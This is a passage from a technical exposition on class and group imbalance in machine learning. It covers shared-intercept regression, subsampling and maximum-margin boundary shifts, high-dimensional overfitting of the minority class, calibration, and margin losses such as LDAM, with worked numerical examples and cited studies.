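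A lending example in the blog post *why might machine learning be unfair* (2016) has less extreme differences between the groups. The features are number of credit cards and SAT score, and the minority is more creditworthy but has lower SAT scores. The best single line denies credit to the entire minority, whereas two lines could identify the creditworthy people in both groups. The post attributes the problem to the majority having more data. But if both groups had a thousand times as many data points, the best single line would be the same.

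### How groups learn from each other's data

Groups seldom follow opposite rules. If their rules agree in part, examples from either group help with the common part. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, analysed a simple case of predicting a number:

y = β·x + c_g + noise.

The d weights in β are the same for both groups, but the constant c_g, called the intercept, differs. For example, pay might rise with experience at the same rate in two regions but start from different levels.

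Suppose a developer fits this model by least squares to n examples, of which n_A come from the minority. If the noise has variance σ², the minority's expected squared error on new data is about

σ² · (1 + 1/n_A + d/(n − d − 1)).

The 1 is the noise, which no amount of data removes. The term 1/n_A comes from estimating the minority's intercept. That estimate is essentially an average over the minority's own examples, and an average of k independent measurements has 1/k times the variance of one measurement. The last term comes from estimating the d common weights, which uses the examples from all groups. The full derivation in *Representation Matters* has one more term, which is negligible when n is much larger than d.

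With 20 features and 10,000 examples, 500 of them from the minority, the last two terms are each about 0.002, so the minority's squared error is about 0.4% above the noise level and the majority's is about 0.2% above. If the developer trained on only the minority's 500 examples, the last term would be 20/479, or about 0.042, and the minority's excess error would be about 11 times as large.

More majority examples would reduce only the last term. Even with a billion of them, the minority would still have an excess of 0.2% from its own intercept. Doubling the minority's sample would halve that excess. Rolf and colleagues generalised this pattern into a scaling law with one term for the number of examples from a group and another for the total number of examples.

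### When unequal samples cost both groups the same

A group with fewer examples need not pay more for the shortage. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, consider a lender or employer who has to use a single linear model for everyone, e.g. for legal reasons. They compare the best such model with one estimated from limited data and calculate how much each group's expected squared error rises. For group g, the rise is

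Tr(Σ_g M).

The matrix M describes the typical errors in the estimated weights, and Σ_g, the average of xxᵀ over the group, describes the size and spread of the group's features. M depends on both groups' sample sizes, but it is the same for both because they share the weights. If Σ_g is also the same, the expected rise is equal for both groups, even if one supplied 500 examples and the other 9,500.

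If a model has a single feature x and its estimated weight is off by 0.1, a group's squared error rises by 0.01 times the group's average x². The rise is 0.01 for a group whose average x² is 1 and 0.04 for a group whose average is 4, no matter which group's small sample caused the mistake.

This is consistent with the intercept example. A model with an intercept for each group has a feature for each group that is 1 for its members and 0 for everyone else. The groups' features therefore differ by construction, and a mistake in the minority's intercept affects only the minority.

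The result covers only the error from estimating a model with limited data, because it compares the trained model with the best shared model for a chosen weighting of the two groups' errors. That shared model can itself fit one group badly. Suppose y rises by 1 per unit of x in the majority and falls by 1 in the minority, the average x² is 1 in both groups, and the minority's error has a weight of 5%. The best shared slope is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.9. Even with unlimited data, this slope adds 0.01 to the majority's squared error and 3.61 to the minority's. Ordinary training on pooled data weights each group by its share of the sample, so a small share can still raise the minority's error in this way.

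The equal increases in error also depend on the developer knowing Σ_g for each group. This is realistic for a lender who has the characteristics of many applicants but repayment records for only a few. If the developer has to estimate Σ_g from the same small sample, least squares can produce an extra effect that raises one group's expected error and lowers the other's. The effect disappears if the groups follow the same rule.

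The increases in error are equal only on average over possible training sets. Fallah and colleagues prove for a simple case with large samples that, if the groups' rules differ, each group has a nearly even chance of a lower error than under the best shared model. When one group gains, the other loses. These swings shrink as 1/√n, while the average increase shrinks as 1/n. For n = 10,000, ignoring constants, these are 0.01 and 0.0001. A developer who looks only at the total increase could therefore miss a much larger shift of errors from one group to the other.

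### A solvable model of two mixed groups

Sarao Mannelli, Gerace and colleagues (2022), in *Bias-inducing geometries*, constructed a classification problem in which they could calculate each group's accuracy. Each group is a cloud of normally distributed points in d dimensions, and the two clouds overlap heavily. Each group has its own linear rule that determines the labels, but a single linear classifier has to serve both. The model has adjustable parameters for

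- each group's share of the data
- each group's variance, i.e. how widely its cloud spreads
- the agreement between the two rules
- how strongly group membership predicts the label
- how common each label is within a group
- the number of examples per feature, n/d.

The calculation assumes that n and d are very large, with a fixed ratio between them. Chance variation then averages out, and a few numbers describe the trained classifier, such as the length of its weight vector and its alignment with each group's rule. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues used the replica method from statistical physics to derive equations for these numbers. Their simulations matched the results, although the method does not give a rigorous proof. They measured unfairness by the ratio of the groups' accuracies and treated a ratio below 80% as high bias.

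As expected, the ratio fell below 80% when one group was small and the rules disagreed. But large gaps also appeared when the two rules were identical, even though one linear classifier could have classified everyone correctly. This happened when group membership predicted the label, and the gaps were larger when data were scarce. A plausible explanation is that most training examples came from a group in which one label dominated, so a classifier with little data leaned towards that label. In this setting, the gap disappeared when each group supplied half of the data.

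When the groups' variances differed, the classifier was less accurate on the more widely spread group even when both groups supplied the same number of examples. A tightly clustered group could have the higher accuracy with only 10% of the data. A developer who wants equal accuracy may therefore have to collect more examples from the more varied group. The model leaves out much of the structure of real data, including any correlation between features beyond the two clouds, so it is better evidence that such gaps can occur than of their size in practice.

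Sarao Mannelli and colleagues also compared training on everyone with training on each group alone, for a minority with 10% of the data. The minority did better with joint training if the two groups' rules were similar enough and the data set was not too small. The majority also gained at intermediate data set sizes, but not once it had plenty of examples of its own. In preliminary tests on real data, Chen and colleagues had also found that separate classifiers raised the error of both groups.

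## Why the maximum-margin boundary shifts toward the smaller class

Extra majority examples can raise a maximum-margin classifier's error on the minority, even when a single boundary would work well for both. Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, traced this effect to the most extreme training examples. They wanted to explain why subsampling (discarding examples from the larger classes or groups until all are the same size) often gives a lower worst-group error than training on all the data.

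### A boundary halfway between two extremes

With one feature and separable data, the maximum-margin boundary is the midpoint between the highest example of the lower class and the lowest example of the upper class. No other example affects it. A larger sample tends to contain more extreme examples because each draw is another chance of an unusual value. If the two classes have distributions of the same shape, the larger class tends to extend further towards the smaller one, which moves the midpoint towards the smaller class.

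Suppose the majority class has 10,000 training examples from a normal distribution centred at −4, and the minority class has 100 from one centred at +4, both with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest majority example lies about 3.85 above its class's centre, and the lowest minority example lies about 2.51 below its own. These two extremes are then at about −0.15 and +1.49, and the maximum-margin boundary is midway between them, at about +0.67.

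The two classes are symmetric about 0, so a boundary there would minimize the worst-class error, at about 0.000032 for each class. Moving the boundary to 0.67 raises the minority's error to about 0.00043, almost 14 times as high, and lowers the majority's to 0.0000015.

In general, the shift is ½(M_p − M_m), where p and m are the sizes of the majority and minority samples and M_n is the distance from a class's centre to the most extreme of its n examples. If the majority grew to a million examples, M_p would rise to 4.86, the shift would grow to 1.18, and the minority's error would rise to 0.0024. Collecting a hundred times as much data from both classes would reduce the shift only from 0.67 to 0.51, assuming the classes were far enough apart to remain separable.

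The shift increases balanced error and worst-class error, but not necessarily zero-one error. If new cases also come in a ratio of 100 to 1, the boundary with the fewest total mistakes is at ln(100)/8 ≈ 0.58. The maximum-margin boundary, at 0.67, produces about 6 mistakes per million cases, compared with 32 for a boundary at 0. It is this close to the best boundary partly by luck. If the centres were at −8 and +8, the best boundary for zero-one error would be at 0.29, but the maximum-margin boundary would still be at 0.67.

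### Distributions with and without an end point

How fast M_n grows depends on the tail of the distribution. Extreme value theory, the branch of probability theory that deals with maxima and minima, sorts many distributions into three types. The Gumbel type includes the normal and exponential distributions. The Weibull type has a finite end point and includes the uniform distribution. The Fréchet type has the heaviest tails, and Chaudhuri and colleagues did not analyse it. (Their abstract speaks of "heavy tails", but their results concern tails like those of the normal distribution, which statisticians usually call light.)

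For the Gumbel type, let U(n) be the value that one draw in n exceeds. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that, for large samples and with high probability, the boundary from the full data is shifted by at least

½(U(p) − U(m))(1 − λ),

whereas the boundary after subsampling is at most ½(U(p) − U(m))λ away from the centre. The number λ compares the chance variation in the extremes with the systematic difference U(p) − U(m). If λ is close to zero, the worst-class error is about 1/p after subsampling. With the full data, it is about the probability that a draw exceeds the average of U(p) and U(m). For normal distributions with 10,000 and 100 examples, these values are 0.0001 and 0.0013. They are higher than in the example above because the theorem places the classes only just far enough apart to be separable.

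At these sample sizes, however, λ is about 1 if the guarantee is to hold with 90% probability, so the theorem guarantees almost no shift. A second theorem gives explicit error bounds for normal distributions, but they are so loose that the majority would have to be more than 10²² times as large as the minority for them to show that subsampling does better with even 70% probability. The theorems establish the direction of the effect for very large samples, but direct calculation is a better guide to its size.

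For the Weibull type, the shift vanishes as the samples grow, because both classes soon have examples close to their end points. Suppose the majority is uniform between −1 and 0 and the minority is uniform between 0 and 1. Among 10,000 majority examples, the closest to zero is about 0.0001 away, and among 100 minority examples, the closest is about 0.01 away. The boundary is then at about 0.005 and misclassifies about 0.5% of the minority. After subsampling, the closest example in each class is about 0.01 from zero on average, but the two distances usually differ, so the boundary is typically about 0.005 to one side or the other. The worst-class error is about 0.5% with or without subsampling, but after subsampling the majority is the worse class half of the time.

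The formal result for the uniform case is weaker than this calculation. It shows that subsampling has at least about a 1 in 16 chance of doing no better than using the full data, which does not prove that the two methods are equally good.

### Why discarding data can help

In the normal example, subsampling leaves 100 examples in each class. The extremes then lie at −1.49 and 1.49 on average, so the average boundary is at 0. The boundary varies between samples with a standard deviation of about 0.3. A boundary 0.3 away from 0 gives a worst-class error of about 0.0001, a quarter of the 0.00043 from the full data.

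The maximum-margin classifier picks the middle of the range of boundaries that fit the training data perfectly. In the example, this range is −0.15 to 1.49 for the full data and −1.49 to 1.49 for the subsample, so subsampling moves the boundary from 0.67 to 0. Standard PAC bounds are correct but don't reflect this shift, because they have to cover every classifier that fits the data perfectly. Discarding examples allows more classifiers to fit, so PAC reasoning suggests that subsampling should hurt. The worst boundary for the minority is at 1.49 in both cases, with an error of 0.6%, but the majority's error at its worst boundary rises from 0.006% to 0.6%.

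Reweighting would not move the maximum-margin boundary from 0.67, because counting every minority example a hundred times does not make any of them more extreme. With unlimited data, however, subsampling and reweighting lead to the same model, as *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* (2024) proves.

Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2022), in *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*, explain the success of subsampling without referring to margins. They consider every possible learning method and all pairs of classes whose densities vary smoothly over an interval. In the worst case, the balanced error exceeds the lowest achievable one by at least

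1/(600·m^(1/3)),

no matter how many majority examples there are. Even a learner that knew the majority's distribution exactly would still have to find out where the minority's density is higher, and only minority examples provide that information. A simple method that divides the interval into bins achieves the same rate, m^(−1/3), on subsampled data. This explains why discarding majority examples may cost little. The extreme-value argument goes further, since it implies that keeping them can do harm, but it applies only to maximum-margin classifiers.

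Outside the worst case, the discarded examples have some value. *Classification Imbalance as Transfer Learning* (2026) derives error bounds whose main term is larger for subsampling than for methods that add minority examples, because subsampling leaves a smaller training set. A developer can also train on many balanced subsamples and average the results. *A replica analysis of under-bagging* (2024) calculates that, for linear classifiers, this average improves as the majority class grows, even if the minority class stays the same size. Well-tuned reweighting with a penalty on large model weights does almost as well.

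### Equal classes with unequal groups

If the classes are equal in size but contain groups of unequal size, the boundary can tilt instead of shifting. Suppose the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds using two features, where the first reflects the bird and the second reflects the background. Waterbirds on water are centred at (4, 2), waterbirds on land at (4, −2), landbirds on land at (−4, −2) and landbirds on water at (−4, 2). There are 10,000 examples of each bird on its usual background and 100 of each on the unusual one. A vertical boundary, which ignores the background, gives the lowest worst-group error.

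We can approximate each group by a disc whose radius is its expected extreme, 3.85 for the large groups and 2.51 for the small ones. The vertical line is only 0.15 from the large discs but 1.49 from the small ones. Tilting it by about 20 degrees puts it 0.59 from all four. This tilted line is the maximum-margin boundary, and it uses the background as well as the bird. The tilt raises the error on the small groups from 0.000032 to about 0.00098 and lowers the error on the large groups to about 0.0000045. Subsampling makes the discs the same size, so the vertical line becomes the maximum-margin boundary.

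The boundary still passes through the origin because the two classes are mirror images. If the classes also differ in size, the boundary can both tilt and shift.

Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that if the difference between the extremes, M_p − M_m, exceeds the distance between the two backgrounds (4 in the example) by enough, the classifier converges to the one that would be best if the small groups did not exist. They also prove that if the difference becomes negligible relative to that distance, as it does for uniform distributions, the classifier converges to the one that ignores the background. In the example, the difference is 1.34, so neither theorem applies.

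In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) had already described this tilt in terms of the size of the weights. Maximum-margin training keeps the weights as small as possible, but fitting all the examples by the bird alone requires large weights. Smaller weights are enough if the model uses the background to classify most of the majority and the bird to classify the rest. This argument holds only if larger samples need larger weights. Nagarajan and colleagues observed this on images of handwritten digits but did not explain it, though they suspected that larger samples contain rarer and harder examples. The extreme-value account makes this idea precise and identifies distributions for which the effect does not matter.

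### Tests on photographs of birds and faces

Chaudhuri and colleagues tested subsampling on two standard data sets. Sagawa and colleagues made the first, Waterbirds, by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the 4,795 training images, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, has only 56 images. In the test images, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. The second data set is CelebA, the celebrity photographs described earlier, in which blond men are the smallest group. Cutting every group to the size of the smallest leaves 224 training images in Waterbirds (about 5%) and 5,548 in CelebA (about 3%).

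The researchers first trained an image network, ResNet-50, on the full data. They then replaced its last layer, a linear classifier with 2,048 features, and trained the new layer on either the full data or a balanced subsample. Because the theory fits best when there are few features, they repeated the test with only four combinations of the features, which account for about 99% of the variance.

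| Data set | Features | Worst-group accuracy, full data | Worst-group accuracy, subsample | Average accuracy, full data | Average accuracy, subsample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 2,048 | 63% | 88% | 89% | 93% |
| Waterbirds | 4 | 66% | 89% | 88% | 94% |
| CelebA | 2,048 | 36% | 83% | 95% | 91% |
| CelebA | 4 | 40% | 83% | 95% | 90% |

Subsampling raised worst-group accuracy by 23 to 47 percentage points. It lowered average accuracy on CelebA but raised it on Waterbirds, probably because half of the Waterbirds test images have the unusual background. The gains were about as large with four features as with 2,048, so they do not depend on having many features.

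The results are consistent with the extreme-value account, but balancing the groups could also have helped for other reasons. Histograms showed that the groups' main features had tails and did not look uniform, but the researchers did not report whether the boundary moved by the amount expected from the extremes.

Later work casts doubt on whether such classifiers get close to the maximum-margin boundary. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) retrained the last layers of image and text networks on held-out data. Even after ten times the usual number of steps, the weights had not converged to the direction of the support vector machine. A group's smallest margin also predicted its accuracy poorly, with correlations of about 0.28 on Waterbirds and 0.5 on CelebA, though each correlation is based on only three training runs. Worst-group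 accuracy did depend strongly on the ratio of minority to majority examples, even with the total number of examples held constant.

An experiment by Nagarajan and colleagues suggests another mechanism. They started with equal groups and copied the majority's images until they outnumbered the minority's by 10 to 1. Copying images doesn't change how extreme a group's most extreme examples are, yet networks trained on the enlarged data relied more on the misleading feature. This is probably because early training steps follow the average example, and later steps take very long to undo their effect.

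### Where the theory applies

In the abstract of their 2023 paper, Chaudhuri and colleagues limited their claim to maximum-margin linear classifiers on separable data. Separability is a strong assumption, since the theorems for normal distributions require the classes to be further apart as the majority sample grows. With fixed centres at −4 and +4 and 100 minority examples, the training classes would start to overlap once the majority reached tens of millions of examples. There would then be no maximum-margin boundary, and the result of logistic regression would depend on many examples instead of only the most extreme ones.

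The theorems also assume that all classes or groups have the same symmetric shape. Suppose the centres are at −5 and +5, and the minority's standard deviation is 2 instead of 1. Its most extreme example lies about 5.0 from its centre, and the boundary shifts by 0.58 towards the majority. Subsampling would increase this shift to 1.25, which still helps the minority, but the two classes would have equal error rates only with a shift of 1.67.

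A network's last layer is linear, but the theory takes the features that layer receives as given. In the tests on photographs, the network had learned those features from the full, unbalanced data, and subsampling affected only the last layer.

For unequal classes with more than one feature, the theorem requires many majority examples to lie more than four times as far from their centre as the most extreme minority example lies from its own. With 100 minority examples from a normal distribution, that distance is about 10 standard deviations, which a normal draw exceeds less than once in 10²³ times. The theorem also assumes that the number of features stays fixed as the samples grow. According to *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025), when there are about as many features as examples, overfitting also distorts the training margins, more so for the minority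 class.

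## Overfitting in high dimensions and the smaller class

With one feature, a maximum-margin boundary can go wrong only by lying too close to the smaller class. With thousands of features, it can also have the wrong orientation, because the learner can fit the training examples using features unrelated to the classes. For example, 4,000 features of random noise can separate almost 8,000 examples labeled by coin toss. The resulting classifier makes no training errors but gets half of new cases wrong.

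Real data contain some signal as well as noise, so the outcome is less extreme, but the same kind of overfitting occurs. In *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*, Jingyang Lyu, Kangjie Zhou and Yiqiao Zhong calculated how much this overfitting reduces accuracy on a large class and on a small one.

### Two clouds of points in many dimensions

In their model, each example has d features. The minority class, a share π of the data, forms a normally distributed cloud centred at a point μ, and the majority forms a cloud of the same shape centred at −μ. The noise in each feature is independent, with standard deviation 1. The signal strength M is the length of μ, which is half the distance between the two centres. Only an example's position along the line through the centres, the true direction, carries information about its class.

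Lyu and colleagues scale the classifier's weights to length 1, so an example's score is its distance from the boundary, positive on the minority's side. Two numbers then determine the error rates. The alignment ρ is the cosine of the angle between the weights and the true direction, so it is 1 for a perfect direction and 0 for a useless one. The intercept b is the constant in the score, and a negative b means that the boundary lies closer to the minority. New minority examples have scores with a mean of ρM + b and a standard deviation of 1. For the majority, the mean is −ρM + b. The errors are therefore

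minority error = Φ(−ρM − b)

majority error = Φ(−ρM + b),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal value is below z. Poor alignment raises both errors, while a negative intercept shifts errors from the majority to the minority.

The theory assumes that the number of examples n and the number of features d are both very large, with a fixed ratio n/d. Below a critical ratio, which depends on M and π, the training data are almost certain to be separable. In that case, the alignment, the intercept and the smallest training margin κ approach fixed values.

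### A limited capacity to push

On separable training data, every margin is at least κ because the learner partly aligns the weights with the random noise in the training examples. This increases the margins of those examples but doesn't help classify new ones, some of which have negative margins.

The ratio of features to training examples, d/n, limits how much a weight vector can raise the training margins by fitting noise. When d is much larger than n, the noise in any two examples is nearly perpendicular, and each example's noise has a length of about √d. A weight vector of length 1 that leans equally towards all n noise directions has a component of 1/√n along each, so it raises every margin by about √d/√n, and the average squared increase is d/n. The weight vector also needs a component ρ along the true direction, which reduces this average to (1 − ρ²)·d/n.

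The same limit appears in the exact problem that Lyu and colleagues derive for separable data, where d need not exceed n. The learner chooses ρ, b and the pushes to maximise κ subject to

ρM + Yb + G + √(1 − ρ²)·ξ ≥ κ, with the average of ξ² at most d/n.

Here Y is +1 for the minority and −1 for the majority, and G is standard normal noise. The first three terms give the margin that a new example would have, and √(1 − ρ²)·ξ is the push that fitting adds to a training example's margin. The best use of the limited capacity is to leave margins above κ alone and raise all the others to exactly κ. The training margins therefore follow a normal distribution with all the probability below κ moved to κ.

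The maximum-margin classifier uses most of this capacity on the minority. If the boundary starts halfway between the centres, moving it slightly towards the minority reduces the push that majority examples need and increases the push that minority examples need. Since there are more majority examples, this frees capacity, which the learner can use to increase κ. Moving the boundary further stops freeing capacity once the total push is the same in both classes. At that point, if 15% of the examples are in the minority, their average push is 85/15 ≈ 5.7 times the majority's.

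Lyu and colleagues simulated this case with n = 10,000, d = 4,000, M = 1.75 and π = 0.15. In each class, the scores of new examples followed a normal curve, and the training scores followed the same curve cut off at the margin, which removed more than half of the minority's curve. Solving their equations for these values gives ρ ≈ 0.72, b ≈ −0.60 and κ ≈ 0.94. Training raises about 61% of the minority's margins to κ but only 18% of the majority's. The minority supplies 15% of the examples but about 60% of the total squared push. On new data, which get no push, the minority's error is Φ(−0.67) ≈ 25%, compared with Φ(−1.86) ≈ 3% for the majority.

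### How much of the error comes from rarity

Part of this gap would remain with unlimited data, because the classifier with the lowest zero-one error favours the larger class.

Let z be an example's position along the true direction, with the minority centred at M and the majority at −M. The ratio of the two normal densities at z is e^(2Mz). The best classifier for zero-one error predicts "minority" when π·e^(2Mz) is greater than 1 − π, so its threshold is

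z = ln((1 − π)/π) / (2M).

For M = 1.75 and π = 0.15, the threshold is ln(5.67)/3.5 ≈ 0.50. The classifier misclassifies Φ(0.50 − 1.75) ≈ 10.5% of the minority and Φ(−0.50 − 1.75) ≈ 1.2% of the majority. A threshold of 0, which minimises balanced error, would misclassify 4.0% of each class.

The table compares these figures with the errors of maximum-margin classifiers for the same M and d. The last four rows come from solving Lyu and colleagues' equations.

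| Classifier | Minority examples | Majority examples | Minority error | Majority error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest balanced error | unlimited | unlimited | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Lowest zero-one error | unlimited | unlimited | 10.5% | 1.2% |
| Maximum margin | 1,500 | 8,500 | 25% | 3% |
| Maximum margin | 6,000 | 34,000 | 18% | 4% |
| Maximum margin | 5,000 | 5,000 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Maximum margin | 1,500 | 1,500 | 11.5% | 11.5% |

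In the simulated case, limited data add about 15 percentage points to the minority's error and 2 points to the majority's, compared with the classifier that has the lowest zero-one error. Rarity and limited data also reinforce each other. A poorly aligned score is weaker evidence about an example's class, so minimizing total mistakes requires relying more on how common each class is. Minimizing zero-one error with the learned direction would move the boundary even closer to the minority and raise its error to about 28%.

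Collecting four times as much data in the same proportions lowers the minority's error to 18%. Lyu and colleagues prove that this error always falls as n/d, M or the minority's share increases. They don't prove this for the majority, whose error rises slightly here. According to their equations, the data stop being separable at about 18 examples per feature, or 72,000 in total. Logistic regression then still raises low training margins, but smoothly instead of moving them all to κ, and the effect fades as n/d grows. With unlimited data, its error approaches 10.5% for the minority and 1.2% for the majority, so more data in the same proportions would remove the overfitting but leave a gap of about 9 points.

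Discarding 7,000 majority examples moves the boundary back to the middle and cuts the minority's error from 25% to 11.5%. The alignment falls only slightly, from 0.72 to 0.69. It falls because the two centres lie opposite each other, so the discarded examples had also helped to locate the true direction. If new cases come in the original proportions, however, the overall error rate rises from 6.4% to 11.5%. In *Restoring balance* (2024), Loffredo, Pastore and colleagues derived exact error curves for support vector machines in high dimensions and found that both removing majority examples and adding minority ones, in combination, improved performance.

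### When features far outnumber minority examples

Lyu and colleagues also prove a theorem for very rare classes, in which the minority's share shrinks as the signal strength and n/d grow. The outcome depends on the number of features per minority example, d/m, where m is the number of minority examples. There are three cases:

- If M² is much larger than d/m, the maximum-margin classifier gets nearly everything right.
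- If d/m lies between M² and M⁴, and far from both, the classifier gets nearly all of the minority wrong, although a larger margin for the minority would make both errors vanish.
- If M⁴ is much smaller than d/m, no choice of margins does better than guessing.

With 100 features per minority example, and ignoring constants, the middle case covers signal strengths from about 3 to 10. At M = 5, the classes overlap so little that a threshold halfway between them would misclassify fewer than one in a million examples. The minority's high error in this case therefore comes almost entirely from limited data. The majority's size doesn't affect which case applies, so collecting more majority examples would not help.

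In a different model, extra majority examples make things worse. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, placed the two centres at right angles, as seen from the origin, so that learning one says nothing about the other. They assumed no intercept and far more features than examples. If r is the ratio of majority to minority examples, they proved that the maximum-margin classifier's error on a test set with equal classes is very likely to be at least

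½·Φ(−c·√n·M² / (r·√d)),

where c is a constant. Once r is large enough relative to √n·M²/√d, this error is at least 1/8, however the developer weights the training examples. The bound counts only mistakes on the minority, which is half of the test set, so an error of 1/8 corresponds to misclassifying a quarter of the minority.

Wang and colleagues explain that the classifier essentially ignores the minority. With so many features, all training examples are nearly perpendicular to one another, so each has roughly the same influence on the weights. The weights therefore resemble a simple sum of the examples, with the minority examples subtracted. This sum contains one copy of the minority's signal for each of the m minority examples, but the noise from all n training examples.

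Mor and Carmon (2025), in *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance*, turned this reasoning into an approximate formula. For two classes, it gives

minority error ≈ Φ(−m·M² / √(n·d)).

Suppose there are a million features, M² is 1,000, and the training set has 10 minority and 90 majority examples. The minority's error is Φ(−1) ≈ 16%, and the majority's is close to zero. Discarding 80 majority examples leaves 10 examples per class (n = 20), and the error becomes Φ(−2.24) ≈ 1.3% for both. Removing majority examples helps the minority because they contribute only noise to its score.

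Mor and Carmon show that adding an intercept in this model makes the error on the smaller class approach 100% as the number of features grows. This happens because the pushes are far larger than the variation among new examples. In the example, the training margin would be about 170 and the intercept about −130, while the scores of new examples vary by about 1, so the classifier would label every new example as majority. Its training accuracy would still be perfect, because the pushes on the minority's training examples are large enough to overcome the intercept.

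Mor and Carmon found a similar pattern with real images, using a nonlinear classifier on features from a pretrained network. Class sizes ranged from 5 to 500 training examples. Ordinary maximum-margin training led to high error on the worst-performing class, especially with an intercept.

### Tests on cells, images and text

Lyu and colleagues looked for the cut-off normal curves in three real data sets. From each data set, they drew an unbalanced sample of two classes and trained a linear classifier on it.

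| Data | Classes | Examples | Features | Minority share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene activity in single cells | two kinds of immune cell | 953 | 2,000 | 20% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | dogs and deer | 555 | 512 | 10% |
| IMDb film reviews | positive and negative | 6,377 | 768 | 2% |

The features were gene measurements for the cell data and came from pretrained neural networks for the photographs and reviews. In all three cases, the training data were separable, the training scores resembled normal curves cut off at the margin, and the minority class had lower accuracy on new data. The reviews were separable even with more than eight examples per feature. Lyu and colleagues later made the same comparison for a classifier that used the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct's internal activations to tell true answers from false ones.

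These tests support the predicted shape of the training scores more than the predicted error rates. They also leave out any effect of imbalance on the features. The image network, for instance, had learned its features from a training set with equal numbers of dogs and deer.

Lyu and colleagues proved the formulas for ρ, b and the two errors only for two normally distributed classes with equal, independent noise in every feature. For correlated features, they only conjecture how the scores behave. For three or more classes, they conjecture that the scores follow a normal distribution cut off by several planes, and a simulation and a test on photographs with three classes showed this pattern. The theorem about very rare classes is more general, since it allows any independent noise whose extreme values are at most about as common as those of a normal distribution.

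### Effects on stated probabilities

A linear classifier can also output a probability for the minority class, usually 1/(1 + e^(−s)) for a score s. On separable data, the weights of logistic regression keep growing during training, which would push every probability towards 0 or 1, so Lyu and colleagues fixed the length of the weight vector at 1.

They measured calibration error, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the actual frequency of the minority among cases with that probability. In simulations with 1,000 examples, 500 features and M = 1, Lyu and colleagues obtained these values:

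| Minority share | Calibration error | Typical difference (square root) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.001 | 3 points |
| 25% | 0.04 | 20 points |
| 10% | 0.12 | 35 points |
| 5% | 0.18 | 42 points |

Overfitting explains little of this increase. The researchers had adjusted the margins to minimise balanced error, which sets the intercept to zero. A score of zero is then equally likely in both classes, so when the minority class makes up 5% of the data, only 5% of cases with that score belong to it. The classifier assigns those cases a 50% probability of belonging to the minority class, and would do so even with unlimited data.

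In the Gaussian model, the correct log-odds (the logarithm of the odds that a case belongs to the minority) are 2ρM·s + ln(π/(1 − π)), but the classifier uses the score s alone. Limited data affect only the factor 2ρM. When the minority's share π is 5%, the equations give a factor of about 0.9, close to the value of 1 implied by using s alone. The missing term, ln(0.05/0.95) ≈ −2.9, accounts for nearly all of the error, and a developer who knows the minority's share can add this term to the score.

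Lyu and colleagues proved that, with margins adjusted in this way, the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities falls as the minority's share, the signal strength or n/d increases. This error also falls when a classifier separates the two classes better. For calibration error alone, they checked the effects of signal strength and n/d numerically, and the evidence for the effect of the minority's share comes from simulations and a similar trend in the film reviews.

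## Setting different margins for large and small classes

A maximum-margin classifier places its boundary equally far from the nearest examples of both classes, which is often too close to the smaller class. A developer can instead set a different margin for each class. Two research teams derived opposite rules for choosing these margins, because one wanted to minimise balanced error and the other zero-one error.

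### A larger margin for the smaller class

Cao, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss*, started from a bound on the error of each class when the data are separable. If class j has n_j training examples and a smallest training margin of γ_j, its error is very likely to be at most about

√K / (γ_j·√n_j),

plus a smaller term that does not depend on the margin. Here K measures how flexible the set of classifiers is. The limit is looser for a small class, but a larger margin can compensate.

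Moving the boundary without turning it takes margin from one class and gives the same amount to the other, so γ₁ + γ₂ stays fixed. Balanced error counts both classes equally, so Cao and colleagues minimised 1/(γ₁√n₁) + 1/(γ₂√n₂). At the minimum, a small move helps one class exactly as much as it hurts the other, which means that 1/(γ²√n) has the same value for both. Solving for γ gives

γ_j ∝ n_j^(−1/4).

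If the small class has 100 examples and the large class has 10,000, the small class gets 100^(1/4) ≈ 3.2 times the large class's margin. If the two margins add up to 2, they are 1.52 and 0.48, and the sum that Cao and colleagues minimised is 0.087, compared with 0.110 for equal margins. They note that the exponent changes from −1/4 to −1/3 if the limits shrink as 1/n instead of 1/√n, which raises the ratio to 4.6.

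To train neural networks this way, Cao and colleagues proposed the label-distribution-aware margin (LDAM) loss. A network computes a score z_j for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, extends logistic regression to several classes. LDAM subtracts a handicap from the correct class's score during training:

loss = −log( e^(z_y − Δ_y) / (e^(z_y − Δ_y) + Σ_{j≠y} e^(z_j)) ), with Δ_y = c/n_y^(1/4).

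The correct class y therefore has to lead by an extra Δ_y to reach the same loss. If the constant c gives a class of 100 examples a handicap of 0.5, a class of 10,000 has a handicap of 0.16. Cao and colleagues also fixed the lengths of the last layer's inputs and weight vectors at 1, since otherwise the network could make the handicaps negligible by scaling up all its scores. They derived the rule for two classes and extended it by analogy to more than two.

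In one test, the researchers removed 90% of the negative reviews from a set of film reviews. A network with ordinary training then misclassified 70.8% of new negative reviews and 2.9% of positive ones. With reweighting, the error rates were 42.1% and 5.2%. They were 30.8% and 4.9% with LDAM combined with deferred reweighting, which starts to weight the classes only late in training.

Much of this improvement may come from the deferred reweighting. Cao and colleagues separated the two effects on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, after removing training images so that the largest class had 100 times as many as the smallest. On a balanced test set, the error was 29.6% with ordinary training and 26.7% with LDAM alone. Deferred reweighting with the same margin for every class lowered the error to 24.9%, and combining it with LDAM's unequal margins instead lowered it only to 23.0%.

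### A larger margin for the larger class

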